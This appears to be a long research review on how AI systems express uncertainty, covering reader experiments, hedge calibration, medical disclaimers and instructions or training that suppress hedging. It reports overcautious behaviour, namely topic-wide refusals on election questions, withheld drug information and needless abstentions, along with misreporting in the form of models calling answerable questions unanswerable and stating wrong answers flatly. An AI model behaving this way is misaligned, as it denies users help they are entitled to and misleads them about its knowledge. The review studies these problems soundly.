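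The first-person wording may have mattered because it drew attention to the AI. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group cited the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question. The experiment didn't establish that the two wordings led to different accuracy. Still, an editor who changes "I'm not sure" to "It's unclear" to fit a formal house style may weaken the warning.

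How often people rely on an answer also depends heavily on the strength of the hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared dozens of phrases in an earlier experiment with trivia questions. People relied on 4% of the answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". A ban that turned all three phrases into flat statements would remove distinctions that readers use. Whether 4% is too low depends on how often the doubtful answers are right.

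### Hedges on the wrong answers

A better test is to hedge answers that are actually wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) did this with a puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. A person who could see the finished pattern told an AI model which piece to place, and the model chose from 24 similar-looking pieces. Instructions such as "the pink piece" were often ambiguous, and the model usually placed a piece without asking which one was meant. They showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who said whether they would accept each placement or intervene. The model had chosen the right piece 36.4% of the time.

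Each participant saw one version of the model's messages, and one group saw the original messages along with the board. The last column below combines the acceptance rates into the percentage of placements that people handled correctly, by accepting a right piece or questioning a wrong one.

| What participants saw | Accepted right pieces | Accepted wrong pieces | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
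| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong pieces only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68% |

The precise description contained no hedge, yet people who saw it accepted wrong pieces 21 points less often. Someone who had asked for a pink spiral could see the mistake if the model reported placing a blue one. This supports the argument that writers should replace vague language with checkable facts.

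Accurate hedges helped further. The researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong pieces and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong pieces fell significantly, from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right pieces didn't change significantly. With these hedges, participants did about as well as those who could see the board.

No real system could place hedges this way, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong. The researchers also tried hedging whenever the model's stated beliefs about the pieces were sufficiently spread out. This rule placed 69% of its hedges on wrong pieces. Acceptance of those pieces fell from 57% to 41%, which wasn't significant. Acceptance of right pieces that the model had hedged fell from 87% to 49%. This is the most worrying result in the experiment, but it concerns only 13 placements and the researchers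 didn't test it for significance. Acceptance of wrong pieces without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance.

The hedges' precision of 69% was only slightly higher than the 64% or so that random hedges would have had, since about 64% of the model's placements were wrong. On the recordings in this experiment, the model's confidence in its chosen piece was no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones. Poelitz and colleagues therefore compared perfect hedges with nearly uninformative ones, and most real systems probably fall somewhere in between.

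Poelitz and colleagues say the medical experiment found that hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. That is true of the comparison between hedged and unhedged answers within a group, but the experiment's main result was that first-person hedges improved accuracy. Random hedges may have done less harm in the medical experiment because people could look things up. In the first-person group, reported use of internet searches rose from 23.0% for unhedged answers to 34.1% for hedged ones, so some people who doubted a correct answer could have confirmed it. In the puzzle experiment, people could only say how they would respond. Asking the model to verify its choice was one option, and it counted as not accepting the choice. In a real exchange, verification might take a few seconds and still end with the right piece in place.

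### Confidence labels

An AI system can also show its confidence outside the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the answers were wrong in ways that could matter. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg for a blood-pressure drug instead of the correct 100 mg. Some screenshots had a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), sources, or sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

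People rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, so confidence level and correctness had similarly small effects on the ratings. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. Nobody needs a confidence estimate once they know the answer, so this doesn't make the indicators useless. The small effect beforehand is more discouraging. But participants only rated a stranger's conversation, and someone about to take 500 mg of a drug might pay more attention to a label of "30%".

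In interviews with eight people, Warren and colleagues found that a percentage can be ambiguous too. Some took "85%" as the probability that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and others as how closely it matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work. A percentage gives the system's level of confidence, but the answer also needs to make clear what the percentage refers to, as in "There is an 85% chance that this dose is correct."

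The placement of uncertainty marks also affects how people act. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on individual words, on relationships between parts of an answer, and on the whole answer. Marking individual words increased people's agreement with the AI without making them better at finding errors. Marking relationships led them to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, although they didn't agree with the AI more often. Detailed marks can apparently make people feel that someone has already done the checking. Marking relationships or the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers, but marking individual words did not.

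### Flat answers and "I don't know"

Readers can also decline to answer, and AI answers seem to make them much less willing to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from an AI model that was nearly always wrong and stated its answers without hedging.

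In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the next experiment, the researchers also measured confidence and paid some participants for accuracy. Among those who weren't paid for it, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Across this experiment and the two that followed, unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI's answers must therefore have replaced some correct answers that people would have given on their own.

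Paying for accuracy helped a little. Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so it made sense to answer only when they were more than 50% sure. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, paid participants declined to answer 39% of the questions without AI and 7% with it. Over the six questions, people lost an average of about 4 cents without AI and about 39 cents with it.

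Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test hedged advice, so they can't say whether "I'm not sure, but I think it was blue" would have made people more willing to decline to answer. The medical experiment suggests it might have helped somewhat. Marcoccia and colleagues also chose questions that the AI would get wrong, but following advice is sensible when the adviser is usually right. Still, their results are a warning about rules that push a system towards false confidence, because people who might have admitted they didn't know the answer are likely to repeat a confident wrong one after reading it.

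### Whether hedging destroys trust

A business that accepts that hedges improve decisions might still worry that customers will stop using a system that sounds unsure, and there is some evidence for this. In the medical experiment, people who had seen first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who had seen flat answers. One complained that the system was "very non-committal". However, the hedges didn't significantly change how trustworthy people thought the system was, and impersonal hedges didn't have the same effect on willingness to use it.

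Expressing uncertainty in numbers seems to reduce trust less than expressing it in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five studies in which researchers added statements of uncertainty to statistics on various topics. People noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figures slightly less, mainly when the researchers expressed it in words. A numerical range had much less effect. When the only hedge was "estimated" or "about", people didn't perceive any uncertainty, so deleting those words would not have removed a warning they had noticed.

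A later pair of studies, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that a general statement of uncertainty consistently made the information seem less trustworthy, and did so more than a range did. Only one of the two studies found that it also damaged trust in the source. The researchers advise against replacing a known range with a sentence like "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

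When shown chatbot screenshots, people who hadn't yet learned whether the answer was right put slightly less trust in chatbots that showed percentages than in those that labelled their confidence high or low. This may be because "30%" conveyed more doubt than "low confidence". Official statistics also differ from an AI's answer, because a range around an unemployment figure suggests careful measurement, while a 30% confidence score suggests that the answer is probably wrong.

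Sounding certain has a cost too, but the user may not discover it until later. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot was right, average trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. In the interviews, people said they would forgive a doubtful answer that turned out to be correct much more readily than a confident one that turned out to be wrong. A business that judges its system by customers' first impressions would miss this. (Developers face a similar temptation in training, because people who rate answers tend to dislike uncertain ones.)

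Some loss of trust is also deserved when a system is wrong half the time, and in the medical experiment, users made better decisions when they trusted such a system less. The objection is more serious for accurate systems, because hedges could drive people away from one that is right 95% of the time and toward a worse source that never hedges. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether this happens.

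### How far the results apply to regulated advice

Of these experiments, the medical one comes closest to testing a ban on hedging, because one group saw only answers with the same content but no expressions of doubt. That group was less accurate than the group that saw first-person hedges. But a ban might also lead a developer to add sources, figures or precise descriptions, and no group in the medical experiment saw answers like that. The results for precise descriptions in the puzzle experiment suggest that such additions could recover much of the benefit of hedging.

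The AI systems in these experiments were also unusually inaccurate. The medical system was right half the time, the puzzle model about a third of the time and the film adviser almost never. Researchers chose these tasks to get enough errors to study, but the low accuracy makes caution look better than it would with a reliable system. If a bank's assistant is right 98% of the time, a hedge that even slightly discourages people from following good advice could do more harm than good, unless it appears mainly on the wrong answers.

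Regulated advice differs from these experiments in other ways, which could work in either direction. A patient with alarming symptoms has more reason to check an answer than a survey participant paid $5, but may also be more frightened and less able to judge the sources. Medical and financial decisions are rarely yes-or-no questions that a quick online search can answer. A needless hedge may only prompt a phone call to a pharmacist when an error is dangerous and checking is easy, but it could lead someone to refuse a treatment that works when checking is impossible.

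A pharmacist who used the same system every day could also learn how often the answers it called "likely" were right, if someone told her which ones were wrong. The participants in these experiments had a single session at most, and many saw only one answer, so they had no track record to learn from.

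## Observation of AI systems: whether their hedges match their confidence

In the experiments on readers, researchers mostly decided which answers included a hedge. When an AI model writes "probably" on its own, the word could reflect real doubt or a habit from training. Researchers have tried to tell which by comparing models' hedges with their errors and with their internal confidence.

### Estimating a model's confidence

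A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each candidate. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) describes confidence measures that use these probabilities. If a model gave a high probability to every token in "The treaty dates from 1879", it was confident in that sentence. But "It was signed in 1879" means much the same thing, and the probability is split between the two wordings, so a model can look unsure of a fact just because there are several ways to phrase it. Some services also don't reveal the probabilities.

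Repeated sampling avoids both problems. Researchers ask the same question several times and see how often the answers conflict. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) defines a model's confidence in a sentence as 1 minus the share of further answers that contradict it. If 3 of 10 answers contradict the sentence, the confidence is 0.7. The model that gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would score 0 on each. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times scores 1, so sampling can't detect every error, but that is acceptable in a test of faithful uncertainty.

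Researchers also have to turn the hedge into a number, so "I am not very sure" might become 0.3. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three common ways to do this: use values that people have assigned to each phrase, learn the values from a small set of examples, or have another model judge the phrase in context.

A common score for the result is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. If the signal is simply whether an answer has a hedge, the formula is

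AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)/2.

A model that hedged 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones would have an AUROC of 0.65. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model that gave 98% confidence for its wrong answers and 99% for its right ones would score a perfect 1 despite its poor calibration.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers but didn't mention uncertainty, so any hedging was unprompted.

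The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and the AUROC was 0.56. The table gives figures for each of the two types of question, calculated from the published rates.

| Questions | All answers: share wrong | Hedged answers: share wrong | Unhedged answers: share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 39% | 64% | 35% |
| Missing a detail | 52% | 64% | 49% |
| Both types | 44% | 64.0% | 40.2% |

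The hedges contained some information about whether an answer was right. Wrong answers were more likely to be hedged even after Sadi and colleagues allowed for differences between questions and between models, so the pattern was not only due to models hedging on difficult subjects. But 40% of the unhedged answers were wrong, and some of the hedged answers were right.

When questions left out details, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Only 5.7% of the answers they attempted stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" would be more useful than "He was probably Apache", because the user could see what the model had assumed. The first version would also pass a filter for hedge words.

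The figure of 75.3% depends on how the researchers classified hedges. They counted "might" and "I think" as hedges but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. Some of the supposedly unhedged errors may therefore have contained "likely", which a ban would also remove. The two raters agreed only moderately on these categories at first, but agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers.

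The share of errors stated without a hedge also varied between models, from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The study didn't include any proprietary models, and it ran the reasoning models at their lowest settings, so the best commercial systems might do better. The results fit Kalai and colleagues' account of how models learn to guess under right-or-wrong grading, but Sadi and colleagues didn't test the cause.

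*MRI-Eval* (2026) examined a more specialised field, using four models' 5,460 free-text answers to questions about the physics and operation of MRI scanners. Hedges predicted errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for every model. Banning hedges from these answers would not have made errors harder for technicians to spot, because the hedges gave no warning of them.

### Whether "probably" has a stable meaning

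A model might write "perhaps" when it is nearly certain, but users could still learn to interpret the word if the model always used it that way. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they estimated the model's confidence by repeated sampling and averaged it over the sentences containing that hedge. They treated the absence of a hedge as another category. They instructed the models to use no more than one hedge per sentence when uncertain, so the results concern hedging on request rather than spontaneous hedging.

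| What Liu and Cohan measured | Range across models |
|---|---|
| Average error in predicting confidence from a hedge, within one question set | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| The same error when predicting from one question set to another | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation in one hedge's confidence across question sets (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Variation between hedges within a question set (same measure) | 0.08 to 0.29 |
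| Agreement between question sets on the ranking of hedges (1 is perfect) | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation between a hedge's confidence and the model's accuracy across question sets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation between a hedge's confidence and how well the wording matches confidence when read as people would read it | −0.66 to 0.68 |

The hedges were fairly predictable within one set of questions but less so across sets, where GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In nine of the 13 models, the correlation with accuracy was above 0.5, so the same word tended to go with higher confidence on easier material. Someone who had learned what a model meant by "probably" on trivia questions could easily misread it on tax law.

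A model can also have low error when its hedges are uninformative. Gemini 3.1 Pro had some of the lowest errors in the study, but its confidence differed very little from one hedge to another. If a model's confidence is about 0.9 whether it writes "possibly" or "almost certainly", its confidence is easy to predict from the word, but readers learn nothing from which word it chose.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one question set to another, but much of this agreement came from the category for answers with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed that category, agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. (It barely changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.) Whether a model hedged at all was often the most dependable signal, which makes a total ban on hedging more harmful than a restriction on vocabulary. A house style that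 replaced "perhaps", "possibly" and "likely" with one standard phrase would keep that signal and lose only some unreliable distinctions between hedges.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found a similar pattern when models interpreted probability words. The models mostly ranked the words as people do, but the probabilities they assigned were distorted. Consistent answers were not necessarily accurate.

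### Putting a known probability into words

A model may hedge badly because it misjudges its own confidence or because it chooses the wrong words for a probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested only the choice of words by giving nine models simulated forecasts to describe. Each forecast was a list of 100 estimates of the same risk, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for the chance of a catastrophic flood. The model chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was. These are separate questions because a forecaster can be very sure that a risk is 50%.

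The researchers scored whether the terms each model chose followed the order of the underlying numbers, and deducted points for terms a model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood and always gave the same description for the same forecast. Qwen3-32B came next at 0.78. All nine models tended to overstate likelihood compared with reference values from the IPCC and other experts, though GPT-5.4 overstated it by only 0.01 on average.

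On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the numbers were. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

The scoring probably made the models look worse than they were. Even the least certain forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have described none of them well, but a model lost points if it never used the term. Under one version of the penalty, a model that used two of the seven terms in perfect order could score no more than 0.53. GPT-5.4's score also rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of each forecast, so the lower score exaggerates a real weakness.

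The likelihood results are more encouraging. If GPT-5.4 can find a suitable word for a given probability, its main difficulty in hedging its own answers may be estimating the probability. An assistant that reports a bank's statistical forecast doesn't have this problem, and it could print the forecast's range instead of choosing a word.

### Public chatbots

People who use a chatbot get a finished answer with no measure of confidence. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. For its first report on the project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff scored repeated answers to 22 questions on five criteria, one of which covered whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty.

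Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive political questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. These answers needed a date or a place more than a hedge. If a rule applies only in England, changing "You must" to "In England, you must" corrects the answer, while changing it to "You may have to" only makes it vaguer. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies between answers given on different days, which a user who asks only once can't see.

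Other organisations have found similar errors stated flatly. Which?, a British consumer group, reported that Microsoft's Copilot wrongly told users they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. The Open Data Institute found that Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of five chatbots on 250 health questions. The researchers used deliberately adversarial questions, which probably raised the error rate. Even so, the chatbots refused to answer only twice, and their answers sounded consistently confident, with few caveats.

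### Medical disclaimers

The disclaimer "I am an AI, not a doctor" describes the speaker and is equally true of the model's best and worst answers, and it is boilerplate if it appears on every answer. A statement such as "This drug is not usually the first choice" qualifies a particular recommendation. Studies of medical caution often combine these two kinds of statement or count only one, which helps explain why their results look contradictory.

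*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 medical questions to models from different years. It counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

| Release year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
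| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The large fall may partly reflect which models were tested, since the 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone and the mix of developers changed from year to year. For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to 68.8% of its chest X-ray answers, and a simple average over the four models from that year is about 10%.

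Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found in 97% of 908 answers to patients' questions. Both studies tested Grok 3. It gave no disclaimers on the medical questions in the first study, but 89% of its answers in the second told patients to see a professional, in some cases urgently. Someone who read only one of the studies could conclude that the model had abandoned caution or that it was almost always cautious, depending on which one they read.

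All four models that Reis and colleagues tested gave more urgent advice when the symptoms were more serious. This urgency reflects the danger to the patient rather than doubt about the answer, since a model can be certain that someone with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance.

How often models include disclaimers also depends on the format of the question, the model and the prompt. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain but in only 28% of answers that involved images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 60.0% to 96.9% of answers about children's hip X-rays, depending on the model. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, a study of questions about Kawasaki disease, GPT-4o included cautionary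 statements in around 70% of its answers with one style of prompt and in 1.3% with another. An operator could therefore remove most disclaimers by changing the prompt, perhaps without intending to.

Removing disclaimers may not hide much risk. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, checked whether disclaimers appeared more often on potentially harmful answers about eye problems. They found almost no relationship for DeepSeek R1. It attached a disclaimer to all five of its answers about a damaged cornea, which were all potentially harmful, and to all five about dry eye, none of which were. It attached none to its five answers about sudden double vision, all of which were potentially harmful. ChatGPT-4o's disclaimers were, if anything, slightly more common where harmful answers were rarer. Each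 model gave only 50 answers, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, separates general disclaimers from warnings about specific treatments. It covers 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. An AI judge found that 85% of the answers recommended consulting a professional and 11% said that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The 85% may be somewhat high, because human coders found such a recommendation in 74% of the answers they checked, compared with 85% for the judge. Statements that the model wasn't qualified appeared in 91% of the answers from Qwen 3.5 Plus but in fewer than 2% of those from 21 other models.

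The warnings about particular treatments were far more consistent. Benzodiazepines are sedatives that can cause dependence, and 539 of the 541 answers that mentioned them for generalised anxiety warned of dependence, set a time limit or said that they were not a first choice. Of the 293 answers that mentioned two antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder, 291 presented them as an addition to other treatment or an option after a partial response. These qualifications are much more useful to a patient than a reminder that they are talking to an AI. A model can also give most of them under a word ban, since phrases like "not a first choice" contain no hedge.

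### Advice under compliance instructions

None of these studies tested an assistant that had been instructed not to speculate. Flathers and colleagues sent no standing instructions, and Reis and colleagues told the models only that they were helpful assistants. There appear to be no well-documented cases from finance, health or law in which a compliance instruction made an assistant evasive or overconfident. An investigator would first need to see the operator's instructions to establish one. The errors that Which? and the Open Data Institute found came from general-purpose models, so they are not evidence about the effects of compliance rules.

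The closest example is the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, which tested three chatbots on 100 questions about the 2024 British general election in the two weeks before the vote. ChatGPT-4o generally answered, while Google's Gemini often declined. Refusals across a whole topic suggest a restriction more than doubt about individual facts. If so, Gemini probably withheld some answers it could have given, which is evasive unless it explained the restriction.

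Flathers and colleagues found a less obvious form of withholding. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that American regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. In response to an open question about what they would recommend, the models mentioned the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to relatives and 18% to patients. For patients, the figure rose to 79% when the question was specifically about medication. The models therefore had the information but often left it out when patients didn't ask about medication.

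There may be good reasons for this. Patients can't prescribe the drug for themselves, and a model might sensibly start with therapy. But a patient who doesn't know a drug exists for her condition has little reason to ask about one. Developers seem to have produced this difference without operator instructions, so an evasive answer from a hospital's assistant wouldn't by itself prove that the hospital's rules caused the evasion.

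### What a ban would remove

The results from Sadi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much harm a ban would do, assuming it deleted every hedge from their data and changed nothing else. The table gives expected Brier scores, where lower is better, for two kinds of reader. The informed reader knows how often hedged and unhedged answers are right. The trusting reader takes unhedged answers as certain and hedged ones as 50% likely to be right.

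| Reader | With hedges | Without hedges | Cost of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.239 | 0.247 | 0.008 |
| Trusting | 0.376 | 0.443 | 0.067 |

The informed reader loses very little from the ban. Hedges from the hypothetical speaker who hedged only her 70% and 50% claims gave a benefit of 0.027, more than three times that loss. The trusting reader loses more, but she does badly even with the hedges. She would do better by treating every answer as a coin toss, which would score 0.250. Nearly nine tenths of her error before the ban comes from unhedged wrong answers.

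A ban on hedging would therefore remove a weak signal from these models. Even without a ban, they would leave about three quarters of their errors unhedged. The same ban would remove much more information from models trained to hedge mainly when they are likely to be wrong.

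## Experiments on AI systems: what changes when their wording is restricted or retrained

Deleting hedges from finished answers changes nothing else in them. An instruction not to speculate might also change which claims a model makes and how often it declines to answer, and training could change its underlying confidence. Researchers have tested several instructions and training methods that affect hedging, though few designed their experiments for regulated writing.

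### Demanding a straight answer

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), which a high-school student posted on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to testing a ban on hedge words. The student used three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 100 questions, half were factual, such as who wrote Hamlet, and half were matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. The student put each question to each model three times, once with a sentence inviting caveats, once with nothing added, and once with the demand "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini then scored the 900 answers for hedging, from 0 (none) to 4 (avoids commitment).

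| Questions | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| All | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

The demand removed most of the hedging. A human rater checked 100 of the scores and agreed exactly with only 67%, but was within one point on 92%. That agreement is close enough to trust a difference this large.

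The student acknowledges that the study didn't measure accuracy. Its factual questions were also so easy that the models hardly hedged even without the demand, so the study can't show whether the demand produced false confidence about facts. A firm answer to a question of opinion may be harmless, since few readers would mistake a recommendation like "Python is the best programming language for beginners" for a measurement.

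The study is therefore good evidence that small models mostly obey a user who forbids qualifiers, but weak evidence about anything else. It didn't test larger models or put the demand in an operator's standing instructions. Just one of the 900 answers illustrates the hypothesis well. In it, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated flatly that eating meat is unethical, then added that it had removed the qualifiers on request and that doing so "was misleading".

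### Errors and calibration under other instructions

Instructions that don't mention hedging can still cause errors. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, gave 17 models standing instructions that were either neutral or asked for concise answers. Asking for concise answers significantly affected 11 of the models on questions about facts and misinformation, and lowered performance by up to 20%. This may be because a short answer has less room to explain that a question rests on a false premise. A ban on hedging could cause similar errors if it also made answers shorter.

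Forcing a model to sound certain might directly lower its accuracy. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers added the opening words of an answer to each prompt. Accuracy was 40% with openings such as "I'm certain" and 47% with openings such as "I think". The models were much older than today's, and supplying the first words of an answer differs from giving an instruction.

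Tone affects stated confidence as well. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated higher confidence when a prompt included approving, critical or even irrelevant remarks. Their stated confidence also became less closely related to their internal probabilities, and telling them to make their reports reflect those probabilities made no significant difference. If an irrelevant remark can raise stated confidence, a test of a ban on speculative language has to compare the ban with both a different added instruction and no added instruction.

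In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) told models to hedge when they were unsure, the opposite of a ban. They used a small model trained on people's ratings to turn the wording of each answer into a probability. They calculated the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model conveys 90% confidence in all its answers and gets 60% right, the error is 0.30. The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. AUROC again measures how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones.

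| Model | Calibration error, plain question | Calibration error, told to hedge if unsure | AUROC, plain question | AUROC, told to hedge if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Both measures also improved for these three models on two other sets of questions. Tao and colleagues left refusals out of the calibration measure, so some of the improvement in calibration may come from the models declining questions they would have got wrong. Permission to hedge still made the models' wording more informative.

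### Refusals

A higher refusal rate can mean that a model has become more honest or more evasive. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gave models an "Unknown" option, then removed it and repeated the questions on which they had chosen it. The models answered about 66% of these correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When asked why they had abstained, they said in at least 94.6% of cases that the question was unanswerable, rather than that they were unable to answer it. Abstaining with a 66% chance of being right may be sensible if an error would be serious, but it is false to tell the user that nobody could answer the question.

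Naming the reply to use when abstaining can by itself make models abstain more, according to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). An operator who writes "Do not speculate. If unsure, say 'I don't know'" has given two instructions, and either could cause the extra refusals. Pressure to answer has the opposite effect. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models judging the offensiveness of texts refused more often when the prompt didn't force them to choose an answer, with Llama 2 13B refusing 74% of the time. Those refusals probably had more to do with the sensitive subject than with doubt, but a rule that demands an answer could suppress both kinds.

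*RefusalBench* (2025) counts needless refusals and missed refusals separately. On one set of questions the correlation between them was −0.78, so fewer needless refusals usually came with more missed ones. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that a carefully written standing instruction increased abstention on questions that called for it. It also found that training models to reason made their answers more accurate but their abstention worse.

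Training can improve a model's choice of when to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with different penalties for wrong answers, then checked how a model trained without a penalty did on the questions they had declined. On difficult mathematics problems, the unpenalised model was right 88.5% of the time overall. The model trained with a 1-point penalty declined 154 problems, and the unpenalised model got only 33.6% of those right. The model trained with a 10-point penalty declined 878, and the unpenalised model got 75.2% of those right. With the larger penalty, the model therefore withheld hundreds of answers that would probably have been correct.

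Learned caution may also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on such questions fell to zero. An operator who replaced the instruction with a house style guide could therefore unintentionally stop the model from abstaining.

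### Suppressing phrases in a model's reasoning

The best evidence against the simple hypothesis is an experiment in which restricting a model's language often improved its calibration. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases in that reasoning that were associated with high confidence. They gave nine models 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each piece of reasoning, they added "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen option.

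They then counted phrases of one to five words and used the counts to predict confidence. Ordinary regression copes badly with so many phrases, so they used Lasso regression, which chooses the weights β that minimise

(1/2D) Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + λ Σ|βⱼ|.

Here D is the number of pieces of reasoning, yᵢ is the model's confidence after the i-th piece, and xᵢ holds that piece's phrase counts, scaled so that long passages don't dominate. The first term penalises poor predictions. The second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero and leaves a short list of phrases that help predict confidence.

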